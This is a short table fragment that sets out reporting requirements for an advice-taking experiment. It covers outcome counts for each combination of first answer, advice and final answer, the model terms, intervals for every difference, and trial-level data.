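| Outcomes | counts, not only percentages, for each combination of first answer, advice and final answer in each group |
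| Model | the terms for people and cases, the estimated variation of each, whether tests were one-sided, and any correction for multiple tests |
| Uncertainty | an interval for every difference, including those that were not significant |
| Data | every trial, with codes for the person, the case and its position in the sequence |
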